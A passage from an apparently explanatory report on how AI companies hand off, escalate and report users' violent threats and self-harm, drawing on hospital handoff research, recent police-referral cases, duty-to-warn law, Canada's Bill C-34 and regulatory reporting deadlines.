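Starmer and colleagues (2023) later studied the programme in 32 hospitals, including community hospitals and departments that treat adults, in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*. The share of spoken handoffs containing all five elements rose from 20% to 66%, and reports of harm linked to handoffs fell by 47%. The fall in harm is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reports came from doctors who had just taken part in a campaign about handoffs. They may have been more alert to problems, or keener to see an improvement.

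Other hospitals have improved the handoffs without measurably helping patients. Stenquist and colleagues built a shortened I-PASS template into their record system and checked 705 written handoffs. Eighteen months later, eight of the nine items they tracked appeared significantly more often. Readmissions, infections, blood clots and delirium did not change significantly. The researchers compared only 1,984 patients and could have missed a modest benefit, and outcomes such as readmission depend on much besides handoffs. They also checked whether each item was present, not whether it was correct. A misuse team that audits its notes by counting completed boxes would also miss incorrect entries.

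### How much the mnemonic does by itself

Starmer's hospitals taught the five-letter mnemonic as part of a much larger program. Heilman and colleagues list two hours of teaching, an hour of simulation, reminder materials, training for senior doctors, and forms for observing handoffs and giving feedback. The nine-hospital study tested all of this together, so it can't show what the mnemonic contributed.

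*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes an Atlanta hospital that gave experienced hospital doctors only the I-PASS mnemonic and a template in their record system, because the full programme was not feasible there. The doctors used the template 45% of the time during the pilot and stopped using it when the pilot ended, although 79% of those surveyed had said they were satisfied with handoffs.

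Interviews with 13 of the staff suggest why. They had to fill in the template for every patient, including stable ones, and suspected that night staff never opened it. Many preferred to send a chat message about the few patients who worried them, because it was linked to the patient's record and they could see a reply. They wanted written handoffs only for patients who might get worse or needed follow-up, and several said that managers would have to make the process compulsory and check that staff followed it. The interviewees volunteered and came from a single hospital, but people elsewhere who fill in forms that go unread probably have similar complaints.

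Monitoring can keep a template in use with little formal teaching. Stenquist's team sent instructions by email during the pandemic, had the department's chairman back the project, and wrote politely to individuals who didn't comply. Even so, use of the "if this, then that" item declined over time. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (Osman Ahmed, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes about two weeks of short daily teaching sessions at a hospital in Khartoum, Sudan. Afterwards, 84% of handoffs included contingency plans, up from 36%, and the receiver repeated the case back in 96%, up from 67%. The observers worked in the same department and knew the purpose of the project, and they did not measure errors or harm.

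Training and follow-up therefore probably matter more than the choice of mnemonic, although no study here compared them directly. Both also take a manageable amount of time. Three hours of training for each of the 34 reviewers at the invented company would take 102 hours, about two and a half weeks of one person's time. Follow-up, with a senior colleague listening to a few handoffs every week, would take more time over a year, and managers are more likely to let it lapse.

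### Where a misuse case changes hands

No AI company has published a study of its handoffs, so the losses in this table are inferred from the hospital research and the few disclosed cases.

| Handoff | What tends to go missing | How to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier to reviewer | Why the software raised the flag; earlier flags that other reviewers dismissed | Highlight the passage; show past flags with the reason for closing each one |
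| Reviewer to investigator | The reviewer's unease; which checks nobody has done yet | An SBAR call, with "not checked" kept separate from "found nothing" |
| Shift to shift | Who owns the case; promised calls; the time of the next decision | An I-PASS note with one named owner |
| Company to police | The model's replies; doubts about identity; time zones; someone to ring back | A report that a stranger can understand, with a number that staff answer at night |

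A classifier can't answer questions as a colleague can, so the reviewer has to supply the repeat-back. The software can, for example, require a sentence on what the user seems to intend before the reviewer can close the case. The sentence takes a few seconds to write and gives the next reviewer something to disagree with. Without it, if the dismissed warehouse worker's four flagged conversations reached four different reviewers, each would see one angry man and a clean record.

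When a reviewer hands a case to an investigator, the most common problem is probably an ambiguous negative finding. "No second account" could mean that the reviewer searched and found none, or that she hasn't searched. An investigator who wrongly assumes she searched will relax too soon.

A language model can draft the summary of what the user wrote, but it won't have a record of what the reviewer told the police by phone. The person going off shift should therefore add the action list and the contingency plans, and check the model's draft. Hartman and colleagues (2024) tested model-written notes for emergency-department handoffs, and doctors rated them a little less useful than physicians' notes (4.04 against 4.36 out of 5) and a little less safe (4.06 against 4.50). Today's models are much stronger and would presumably do better.

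Losses also accumulate across handoffs. If each handoff preserved 85% of what matters (an invented figure) and each person knew only what the last one told them, about 52% would remain after four handoffs. Attaching the full saved conversation to the case prevents much of this loss, because each new person can read the original words.

### A note for the invented threat

The reviewer on the evening shift hands the swimming-coach case to the night reviewer at midnight. A hurried note appears beside a full one.

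| Element | Weak note | Full note |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Nasty one, but under control. | Level 2. He may shoot someone at 9 a.m. on Sunday, nine hours from now. The police have not confirmed that they have found him. |
| Patient summary | Angry guy threatened his old swimming coach. Drunk. | At 11 p.m. he wrote that he would shoot his former coach, whom he named, when the doors open for a competition. The pool's calendar lists one at 9 a.m. He says he has his uncle's shotgun, which nobody has verified. The club dismissed him, and three weeks ago he wanted help with an appeal. On a second account, he asked on Saturday afternoon about parking at the pool. His billing address and phone number point to the same town. He may just be drunk and angry, but the parking question came hours before he mentioned drinking. |
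| Action list | Police called, accounts paused. Monitoring. | The investigator rang the police at 11.45. I saved the evidence and paused both accounts at 11.52. At 12.30 you search for new accounts by phone number, payment card and device, and the investigator asks the police whether they have found him and warned the coach. Repeat both every hour until the police have found him. |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | | If he opens a new account or writes that he has left home, ring the police first and then page the investigator. If the police haven't found him by 2 a.m., the investigator asks what they will do to protect the pool. If they find him without a gun, the specialist reassesses the case, and nobody lowers the level before then. If the account turns out to belong to someone else, tell the police at once. |
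| Synthesis by receiver | "Got it." | The night reviewer summarises the threat, her tasks and the 12.30 deadline. |

In the weak note, "monitoring" doesn't assign anyone a task, and the night reviewer could take "police called" to mean that the danger has passed. The note is true, and a reviewer could easily write it after a frightening hour.

Suppose she repeats the case back and says that officers are at the man's house. The evening reviewer can correct her, because the police have only taken the report. If she had just said "Got it", neither of them would have discovered the mistake, and the 12.30 call might have seemed unnecessary.

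The full note takes about two minutes to read aloud, and only open cases at levels 1 to 3 need one. Reviewers dismiss hundreds of flags in a shift, which is far too many for full notes. The Atlanta doctors' experience suggests that if a company required a note for every flag, reviewers would soon stop writing them altogether.

### The police report as the last handoff

A police officer who receives a referral has never seen the case, may not know how a chatbot works, and usually can't look at the account. A report can also pass through several agencies before it reaches that officer. In 2026, OpenAI reported a Brazilian farmer to the FBI. According to Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026), the report then went from the FBI to a cybercrime laboratory in Brazil's justice ministry, and from there to the civil police of the state of Espírito Santo.

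The man had allegedly written that he would hire a gunman to kill his son to avoid paying child support. He had also mentioned attacks on schools, churches and public officials. The messages gave 20 June as the date. The state police received the report on 16 June and arrested him on 19 June as he left work. Any of the three transfers could have used up the four days between the report and 20 June, and the public record does not show how long OpenAI or the FBI had held the information before the 16th.

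The man told the police that he had used the chatbot but denied intending to kill his son. He left custody with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching the boy, according to a BBC report that Rijo relays. No public evidence confirms or refutes his lawyer's complaint about the missing replies, but those replies could matter a great deal. In a hypothetical exchange, a user types "yes, and use the poison as well". The message is a plot suggestion if the model had just offered to continue a crime story, but it looks like a confession if the model had just asked about the user's plans for Saturday. The replies could also show that the model had encouraged the user, and a company might prefer not to send that evidence.

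Brazilian criminal lawyer Leonardo Tajaribe Jr. (2026), in *Quando a IA comunica um crime*, argues that a conversation with a chatbot can justify opening an investigation but would hardly support a conviction by itself. Prosecutors need other evidence, and the police had seized the man's phone to look for signs that he had hired anyone. The defence must also be able to find out who had access to the conversation, how they preserved it and whether it is complete.

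A company can meet most of these demands when it writes the report. It should send an unbroken stretch of the conversation, including both sides, and mark any cuts. It can leave out unrelated chats to protect the user's privacy, but removing the AI's replies adds almost no protection. A digital fingerprint of the saved original would let a court check that nobody has altered the copy.

The report should open in I-PASS order, with the danger and its deadline before any account of how the company found it. Times need a time zone, because a message sent at 11 p.m. in Espírito Santo is logged under the next day's date if the company uses UTC. The report should also separate what the user wrote from what staff inferred, so that "he says he has a shotgun" doesn't become "he is armed" after the report has passed through two agencies.

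The investigator can ask the first officer who takes the call to repeat the name, the address and the deadline. She can then write down the officer's name and a reference number. She can't do this with a police force that receives the case three transfers later, so the report has to make sense on its own, and it should include a phone number that the last recipient can ring at any hour.

### Reports that nobody can use

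The largest body of evidence on reports from technology companies to the police concerns child sexual abuse. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children passes companies' reports on to police forces. American law requires the reports but lets the companies decide most of what they contain.

For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 66 people at companies, at the center and in law enforcement. Police officers said they received more reports than they could investigate, and the reports contained little to show which ones would lead to a child in danger. Many left out basic information about the user or the context. Companies often did not tick the box indicating that a file was spreading as a meme, so officers could spend time investigating someone who had shared it in outrage or as a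 bad joke.

A report can also cause legal delay if it does not state that a member of the company's staff has viewed a file. Without that statement, the center generally can't open the file, and police may need a warrant to do so. A company such as Anthropic finds most of the material it reports by hash-matching, which doesn't require anyone to look at the file. Opening every file would speed up some investigations but expose staff to a lot of abuse imagery. Opening only the files in the small group of reports that suggest a child is in immediate danger seems a reasonable compromise, since delay does the most harm in those cases.

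The interviews show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are, and some things have improved since. The REPORT Act, signed in May 2024, requires companies to keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days, so police have longer to ask for whatever a report left out. The center also began letting companies bundle reports about the same viral file, which is partly why the number of reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024.

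A similar problem has since appeared in AI-related reports. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the center received more than a million of these reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had found abuse material in data it gathered to train its models. The center said it could not act on Amazon's reports because they did not show where the files came from. A company can find gaps like this by asking the police and the center, a few times a year, which of its reports they could not use and what was missing.

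## Telling the police, a family or a regulator

American companies must report child sexual abuse material when they find it, but no federal law makes them report a user's threat to kill someone. An AI company therefore usually decides for itself whether to warn anyone, under rules that lawmakers and courts mostly wrote for email providers, doctors and therapists.

### Laws that allow or require a warning

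| Rule | Effect | Who gets the warning | Does it apply to AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act, emergency exception | Allows disclosure | American government agencies | Unsettled |
| US health-privacy rules (HIPAA), serious-threat exception | Allows disclosure | Anyone able to reduce the threat, including the target | Generally not, since they cover health providers and insurers |
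| California's rule for psychotherapists | Requires steps to protect the victim | The victim and the police | No, though plaintiffs want courts to recognise a similar duty |
| US child-abuse reporting law | Requires a report | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | Yes |
| Canada's federal privacy law for businesses (PIPEDA) | Allows disclosure | Anyone who needs the information because of an emergency | Yes, for users in Canada |
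| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Requires a report of suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Police or courts in the country concerned | Only if a chatbot counts as a "hosting service", which is unsettled |

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing their contents. But a company may give relevant messages to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

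The Act may not cover chatbots. An email provider passes a message from one person to another, but a ChatGPT user writes to OpenAI's own software. OpenAI could count as the recipient, and recipients may generally disclose what they receive. The Act's rules on stored data may not apply either, because they protect only material that the company may not read for other purposes, and AI companies often train their models on chats. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge litigation found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied, which leaves the question open. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) also leaves it open and uses the exception only as a model of a fair rule.

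If the Act does apply, its emergency exception covers disclosure only to government agencies, so a company could not rely on it to show the messages to the intended victim. The Act defines these agencies as American ones, so on a literal reading the exception does not cover sending a conversation directly to Canadian or Brazilian police. Reporting through the FBI, as OpenAI did in the Brazilian case, avoids that problem, but the FBI then has to pass the report on.

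The best-known duty to warn comes from therapy. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who held the student briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and the student killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California law now protects therapists from liability if they make reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Telling the police did not protect Tarasoff, so an AI company that calls only the police should ask whether they will warn the target.

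British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on a duty to warn that no court has applied to an AI company, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) also calls it uncertain whether OpenAI owed such a duty. Cheon and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholar Lior for a narrow duty, modelled on *Tarasoff* and decided case by case.

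A duty to warn can backfire. Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states and found that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims were associated with about 5% more homicides, perhaps because patients stopped confiding or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is weak evidence on its own, since many other things affect a state's homicide rate. But fear of being reported could have a stronger effect on AI users, who can switch to a model that runs on a home computer, where nobody else will read the conversation.

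If a company discloses information because of an emergency threatening someone's life, health or security, Canada's PIPEDA requires it to tell the person the information is about, in writing and "without delay". American law has no such requirement. A separate PIPEDA clause lets a company report a suspected crime to a government body on its own initiative without giving this notice. The company's lawyers need to choose before an emergency which clause staff will rely on, because the choice affects whether the company must tell the user about the report.

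### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. By 5 December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of testimony on the bill left, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) warns that the Act may take years to come fully into force, because regulations still have to supply most of the detail.

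The bill would not require anyone to report a threat to the police. Under the first-reading text published by the Parliament of Canada, a social media company would have to send a new Digital Safety Commission a safety plan that includes its criteria and processes, "if any", for deciding when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or another force that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. The plan would also have to give the number of notifications, the name of each agency notified and the circumstances of each case. The public version would have to leave out the circumstances.

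Section 58 would make chatbot companies disclose their criteria as well, according to an Epoch Times article by Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which is campaigning against the bill. The Commission would also issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told The Logic that any threshold the government sets would have to be very narrow.

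Section 51 would affect on-call staff more directly. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a person available at that moment. In the invented swimming-coach case, the reviewer left the man's accounts open so that she could watch what he wrote. Under section 51, the software would have had to interrupt him first, and he would have known that he had been detected. The section sets no length for the interruption, so the conversation could perhaps resume.

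Neilson argues that vague duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to send the police false alarms. He also suggests that a crisis service could include the RCMP, but section 51 covers directing the user to a service and does not tell the company to send the conversation anywhere. Any pressure to over-report would more likely come from the Commission's guidelines, which nobody has seen yet.

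Before the bill appeared, the law professor Michael Geist argued in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that a chat is more like a search query or an email than a public post, so it deserves the same protection from monitoring. He wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. The rule on referral criteria is close to that, but section 51 is also close to the monitoring he warned against, because software can't interrupt a threat without analysing the conversation. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, also criticises MPs for defending the decision to leave dozens of key issues to later regulations.

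### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds read

In August 2025 OpenAI announced that it might refer a case if human reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The public wording did not mention a target, means or timing. In February 2026, however, the company said that users no longer had to discuss all three for a case to be referred, which suggests that staff had been treating them as requirements or nearly so.

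In April 2026 OpenAI published the looser test. The risk must still be "imminent and credible", but staff may find a "potential risk" of violence even when the user does not state the target, means and timing. For example, a user might write that he has bought a rifle and will get revenge on his old school, but never say when. His case would fail a test that required a stated time. Under the looser test, reviewers can infer how close he is to acting from the purchase and the rest of the conversation.

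The test still uses the word "imminent" after the change, although an attack eight months away, as at Tumbler Ridge, is not imminent in the ordinary sense. OpenAI says it would refer the same account today, so its reviewers must now be judging imminence by how ready someone seems to act, or using the word loosely. Either approach could save lives, but users can't tell from the published test which one the reviewers use.

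Anthropic's consumer terms reserve the right to report a user's inputs, outputs or actions to the police "at our sole discretion". Its privacy policy allows disclosure that the company believes in good faith is reasonably necessary to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property". According to its page about government requests, the company normally requires valid legal process, except in an emergency that may result in "imminent physical harm or death".

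The strictest of these wordings is therefore on a page about government requests. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, assumes that the Florida report fell under that emergency exception. Cheon and colleagues read the exception as covering only disclosures that somebody has asked for. If they are right, Anthropic has published no requirement that harm be imminent before it makes a report on its own initiative.

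### Eight conditions for a justified referral

Cheon and colleagues start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that information comes with the norms of the setting where someone shared it, so passing it to a new recipient or using it for a new purpose needs its own justification. They follow a chat through five stages (conversation, detection, review, referral and later use) and ask what changes at each one. Even if every step seems small, the user's words can end up in a very different setting from the one where they were written.

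They derived eight conditions from this, drawing on HIPAA, California's rules for therapists and the emergency exception for stored communications. A "required" condition must always hold, a "presumptive" one can give way only under a narrow exception the company has published in advance, and a "recommended" one adds protection but is not essential. They then looked for these conditions in 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, collected in October 2026.

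| Condition | Strength | What the companies' documents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is of serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to such risks |
| The harm is about to occur | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to imminent risks |
| The person, place or group at risk is identifiable | Presumptive | No company requires this |
| A human decides on the basis of facts in the conversation, and the company publishes the facts that count | Required | Only OpenAI describes human review before referral; no company publishes the deciding facts |
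| The recipient suits the risk, so self-harm does not go to the police | Recommended | Only OpenAI separates the two |
| The company sends only the information needed | Required | Only Microsoft mentions a limit, and it promises just "limited information" |
| The state separately controls the use of the chat to punish the user | Recommended | Not assessed, because it is a matter for lawmakers |
| Users know the criteria and procedure in advance, and hear about a referral once the danger has passed | First part required, second recommended | Only OpenAI publishes both criteria and procedure; no company promises to tell users afterwards |

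OpenAI's lead depends on how one reads its documents. Its safety notice is narrow, but its privacy policy, updated in September 2026, still allows sharing with governments to protect the company's rights and property, and neither document overrides the other. The three evaluators, who also co-wrote the paper, first gave priority to the broad provisions, under which no company limits referral to danger to life. They then gave priority to the specific notices and rejudged seven of the 48 entries, which moved OpenAI ahead on the first two conditions. All three agreed on 41 of the final 48 entries, which shows that they applied the rules consistently but not that the rules are right. The study also can't show how staff at any of these companies decide real cases.

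The exception to the second and third conditions matters most for on-call staff. A referral can be justified without a known target or date if there is concrete evidence of the user's means and preparations, and a human has confirmed both an intention to attack and a realistic chance of carrying it out. Someone who writes that he has bought a gun for an attack but has not chosen a day would qualify, while someone who writes "I want to kill them" in anger, with no sign of preparation, would not. The invented warehouse worker, who asked how to buy a rifle and never named a target, probably would not qualify either. His case calls for a warning, account limits and another review within days. He would qualify if he turned out to have bought the rifle for an attack.

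Publishing the deciding facts would help ordinary users more than attackers. It could teach attackers what to leave out, but a careful attacker can already guess that naming a victim and a date will attract attention, and Cheon and colleagues ask for the factors and exceptions, not the detection method. A better reason for caution is that a company's staff can come to treat a published list of facts as a list of requirements that must all be met, which may be what went wrong with target, means and timing.

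### The Florida arrest

The Florida case of September 2026 clearly met all of these thresholds. At 5.10 a.m. on 26 September, the woman allegedly told Claude that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office right now. At 1.07 a.m. the next day, she allegedly said that this was her "last chance" and that she had a new gun. Dellinger takes the times and wording from local reporting on the arrest report. She had identified a place, a weapon and a time, and Anthropic judged the threat credible, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*.

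Officers arrested her at home without incident. She is charged with making written threats, a second-degree felony in Florida that carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

The charge raises a different question from the report. Florida's law covers a threat sent in a way that lets another person view it. Prosecutors could argue that Anthropic's staff can view chats, and her lawyers could reply that she was writing to software and expected no reader. Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge decide separately whether a referred chat can be used to punish the user for the chat itself. The police could still use it as evidence of other crimes. A company could then report an urgent threat without also starting a prosecution over what the user thought of as a diary entry.

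The sheriff's office that received the report was also the target of the threat. Warning the office made sense, but a report like this sends officers to arrest someone who has just threatened to shoot them. When the target is a police force, a company could also tell a state or federal agency and ask whether another force should make the visit.

### What silence costs, and what a report costs

The case for reporting is strongest when only somebody outside the company can stop the harm. Closing an account doesn't remove a user's access to guns, as Tumbler Ridge showed. The police can visit, talk to relatives, check for weapons and warn the target, while the company has only what the user typed. A death can't be undone, while a wrong report can be remedied, at least in principle, by an apology, a dropped charge or compensation.

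Even at a reasonable threshold, most reports will concern people who would never have hurt anyone. Many will have been venting, and some asking for help. A report brings officers to their door and gives their private writing to people who may use it in court. These harms fall more heavily on speakers of some dialects or languages if reviewers misread those as more threatening.

Fear of being reported can reduce safety as well as privacy. Cheon and colleagues cite studies which found that views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles, and searches that might interest the government, fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013. They call this evidence analogical because it concerns states watching searches. If chatbot users react in the same way, some dangerous people will stop writing the messages that lead to flags. Publicising a few well-founded reports probably has little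 effect of this kind, but publicising mistaken ones could have a large effect.

Taken together, the two sides' arguments support reporting some worrying chats but not all. The best cases to report are those with evidence of preparation, because they are the most dangerous and the user is least likely to have been only confiding. Without such evidence, the company can usually warn the user, limit the account or have an investigator reread the case before involving the police.

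### Why self-harm goes to someone else

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. Sam Altman qualified this in September, writing that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

There are several reasons to treat self-harm differently. Suicide is not a crime in most countries, and by reporting, the company would break the trust of the person at risk. Cheon and colleagues cite research in which people hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they feared coercion. They also cite a legal scholar's warning that automated suicide detection can lead to confrontations with the police or unnecessary hospital stays.

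OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users it reported in October 2025. Sending the police to 1% of them would mean 12,000 visits a week, hundreds of times the company's recent rate of referrals for violence.

Crisis lines have faced this choice for decades. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2016) studied 491 calls to the American suicide prevention line from people counsellors judged at imminent risk. Counsellors got the caller to help keep themselves safe in about three-quarters of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter. The line, now called 988, has reported that under 2% of all contacts lead to an emergency dispatch.

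Counsellors can keep even most of the highest-risk callers safe without force because they are talking to them. A reviewer reading a log can't talk to the user, so a company that sent the police whenever the risk looked imminent would override the wishes of many people whom a conversation might have helped. The better first step is to get the user talking to a trained person. The study can't show what would have happened to the callers who got an unwanted visit if nobody had come.

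The Washington Post counted 178 people whom American police shot and killed between 2019 and 2021 after someone called for help on their behalf. Nobody has a reliable count of all police visits to people in crisis, so the risk of injury per visit is unknown. It is probably higher where officers are armed and there is no mental health team to send instead. No study seems to compare what happens to similar people in crisis with and without a police visit, so a specialist has to weigh a small but unknown chance of serious harm against the danger of doing nothing.

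Facebook chose differently. In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that its detection system had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. Facebook did not publish how many of them were in danger or how the visits ended, so the number doesn't show whether its policy was better.

Most of the alternatives involve someone who can talk to the user.

| Who | How it works | Main weakness |
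|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | The chatbot shows local helplines and encourages the user to ring | The user may not ring |
| Parent | OpenAI and Meta alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's, after human review | The parent may be the danger, and many teenagers have no linked account |
| Trusted contact | An adult names someone in advance; OpenAI alerts that person after human review | Only people who set it up benefit |
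| Ambulance | Staff call emergency services where the user lives | Staff need an accurate location, and the police may come too |

OpenAI introduced its trusted-contact feature on 7 May 2026. ChatGPT first tells the user that the company may notify the contact. A small trained team then reviews the case and aims to finish in under an hour. The alert contains no chat details or transcripts. An hour is reasonable for someone whose thoughts are worsening, but too long for someone who has already taken pills. The feature gives users more control than a police report does because they choose the recipient before the crisis.

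Meta has a lower threshold for alerting parents, and says it will lean towards telling them when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. That makes sense if most parents will help, but it is a serious mistake when the teenager is distressed about a violent parent. Reviewers therefore need to check the conversation for signs of abuse at home before sending an alert.

A company still needs an exception for a suicide attempt that has started or is minutes away. If the user won't call for help and staff know the location, staff should call an ambulance and tell the dispatcher what the user has taken or plans to do. They should ask for a mental health team where there is one and mention any weapon, because officers who arrive unprepared are more likely to react badly.

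### Deadlines for telling regulators

AI safety laws add reports that have little to do with whether the police need to visit someone.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm from a model, death or injury after theft of its weights or loss of control, or certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
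| SB 53, urgent cases | Such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Broadly similar incidents | 72 hours after the company determines that one occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
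| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |

Companies can choose to follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved.

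Most critical misuse reports will not trigger any of these rules. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A single murder planned with a chatbot's help would fall far below that threshold. The EU rules can cover a single death if the model contributed to it, directly or indirectly, so a company may have to report a killing in the EU that it would not have to report in California.

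If a company discovers at 11 p.m. on a Friday that a model has helped someone who may be about to release a pathogen, California's 24-hour deadline ends on Saturday night. A New York deadline that started at the same moment would end on Monday night. A legal team that works only on weekdays would miss the first deadline and have one day left for the second. The person on call should record when staff first knew of the incident and page the regulatory lawyer once the police have the case. Calling the police probably meets California's 24-hour duty, but the company still has to send the 15-day report to the Office of Emergency Services.

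### A sequence for the decision

These steps start once the duty lead has had the chance to refuse a referral, or once a specialist decides that someone outside the company should know.

1. **Choose whom to tell.** For a threat to other people, staff tell the police where the target is, and where the user is if that is a different place. For self-harm, they use the crisis line, parent or trusted contact unless an attempt is under way. Child sexual abuse material goes to the national center, and a child in immediate danger also needs a call to the local police. In a cyberattack, the victim comes first. If a user threatens both to kill his family and to kill himself, the threat to the family goes to the police and the user gets crisis support as well.

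2. **Check who is receiving it.** Staff should use a number from a list prepared in advance or from the force's official website, never one from the user's chat or an incoming email. Emergency numbers don't work across borders, so someone in San Francisco who dials 911 reaches San Francisco. An impostor may also ring back pretending to be the officer on the case. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given user data to hackers who sent forged emergency requests. In its *Government User Data Request Policy*, OpenAI (2026) makes officers use an online portal and give their name, the nature of the emergency, the reason there is no time for a warrant and the exact records they need. Anyone who asks for more than the original report contained should go through the same check.

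3. **Decide how much to send.** Besides the unbroken stretch of conversation described earlier, the police need the evidence that the threat may be real and whatever helps them find the user and the target. They don't need the user's medical questions or love life unless these bear on the danger. The company should save the rest and tell the officer how to obtain it with a warrant. OpenAI keeps data for 90 days at the authorities' request and extends this by another 90 if they ask, and it warns that it may not otherwise retain records. An officer who doesn't know this may ask too late.

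4. **Decide when to tell the user.** A notice sent while someone is armed and angry could start the attack, so it should normally wait until the police confirm that the danger has passed. Somebody should own a date for looking at the question again, such as 30 days later, because otherwise the notice will never go out. If the police want a longer delay, they should give a reason, and staff should record it. Local law can change the answer. PIPEDA's emergency clause requires written notice without delay, while Bill C-34, in its provisions on telling users about action against their posts, would forbid social media companies from mentioning a report to the police. The notice should state what the company sent, to whom and why, and how to dispute it. It matters most for a user whom the police have cleared, who may otherwise never learn why officers came to the door.

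## Rehearsing, measuring and reviewing

Some steps in a misuse protocol go unused for months. A small team might call a foreign police force only twice a year, and a wrong phone number could go unnoticed in its instructions between calls. Hospitals have a similar problem because cardiac arrests are rare on ordinary wards, so some stage unannounced simulations to see what happens.

### Unannounced drills

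*In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2023) describes 36 simulated cardiac arrests in four Danish hospitals, held on day and night shifts and at weekends. A mannequin lay in an ordinary ward bed, and staff had to summon the real arrest team with their usual phones and equipment. The drills exposed 30 faults in the system, not counting mistakes in treatment. Twenty-five of the faults affected treatment, most often by delaying it.

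Sixteen of the 30 faults were in software, and 12 of those were in the phones, pagers and alarm panels that staff use to call for help. Some phones never received the emergency call, and others received it but could not accept it. In one drill the call gave the wrong location, so the team went to the wrong place. The hospitals could have prevented all but one of the faults. Training in a simulation centre would not have revealed most of them, because it leaves out the alert and the journey to the patient.

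This evidence applies to an AI company more directly than most evidence does, because the company also relies on phones, software and a rota to wake the right person. An investigator's phone may silence the page at night, or the rota may still list someone who has left the company.

Drills don't always have to be unannounced. Truchot, Raymond-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *IN SITU*, compared 13 announced drills with 5 unannounced ones in a Quebec emergency department. Both kinds revealed about one hidden hazard per drill, and staff preferred to know in advance. The hospital cancelled four of nine planned unannounced drills and four of 17 planned announced ones. In the hours after an unannounced drill, an average of 8.4 patients left without being seen, compared with 4.3 after an announced one. Five unannounced drills during a pandemic are too few to show that the surprise caused the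 difference, but any drill can take staff away from real patients.

In the announced drills, staff came in before their shifts, so the drills didn't test whether a page reaches someone who is busy or asleep. *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* gives this as a reason to run unannounced drills, which also test whether the team can find the patient from the operator's message.

An AI company could use announced drills to practise judgement and unannounced ones to test the paging chain. For an unannounced drill, a colleague writes a threat from a test account at 3 a.m., and the company times the response. The duty lead has to know that the threat is fake so that nobody calls the police, and should stop the drill if a real level 1 or 2 case comes in. Staff can rehearse the police call separately, with a force that has agreed to take part.

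### Whether practice helps in real emergencies

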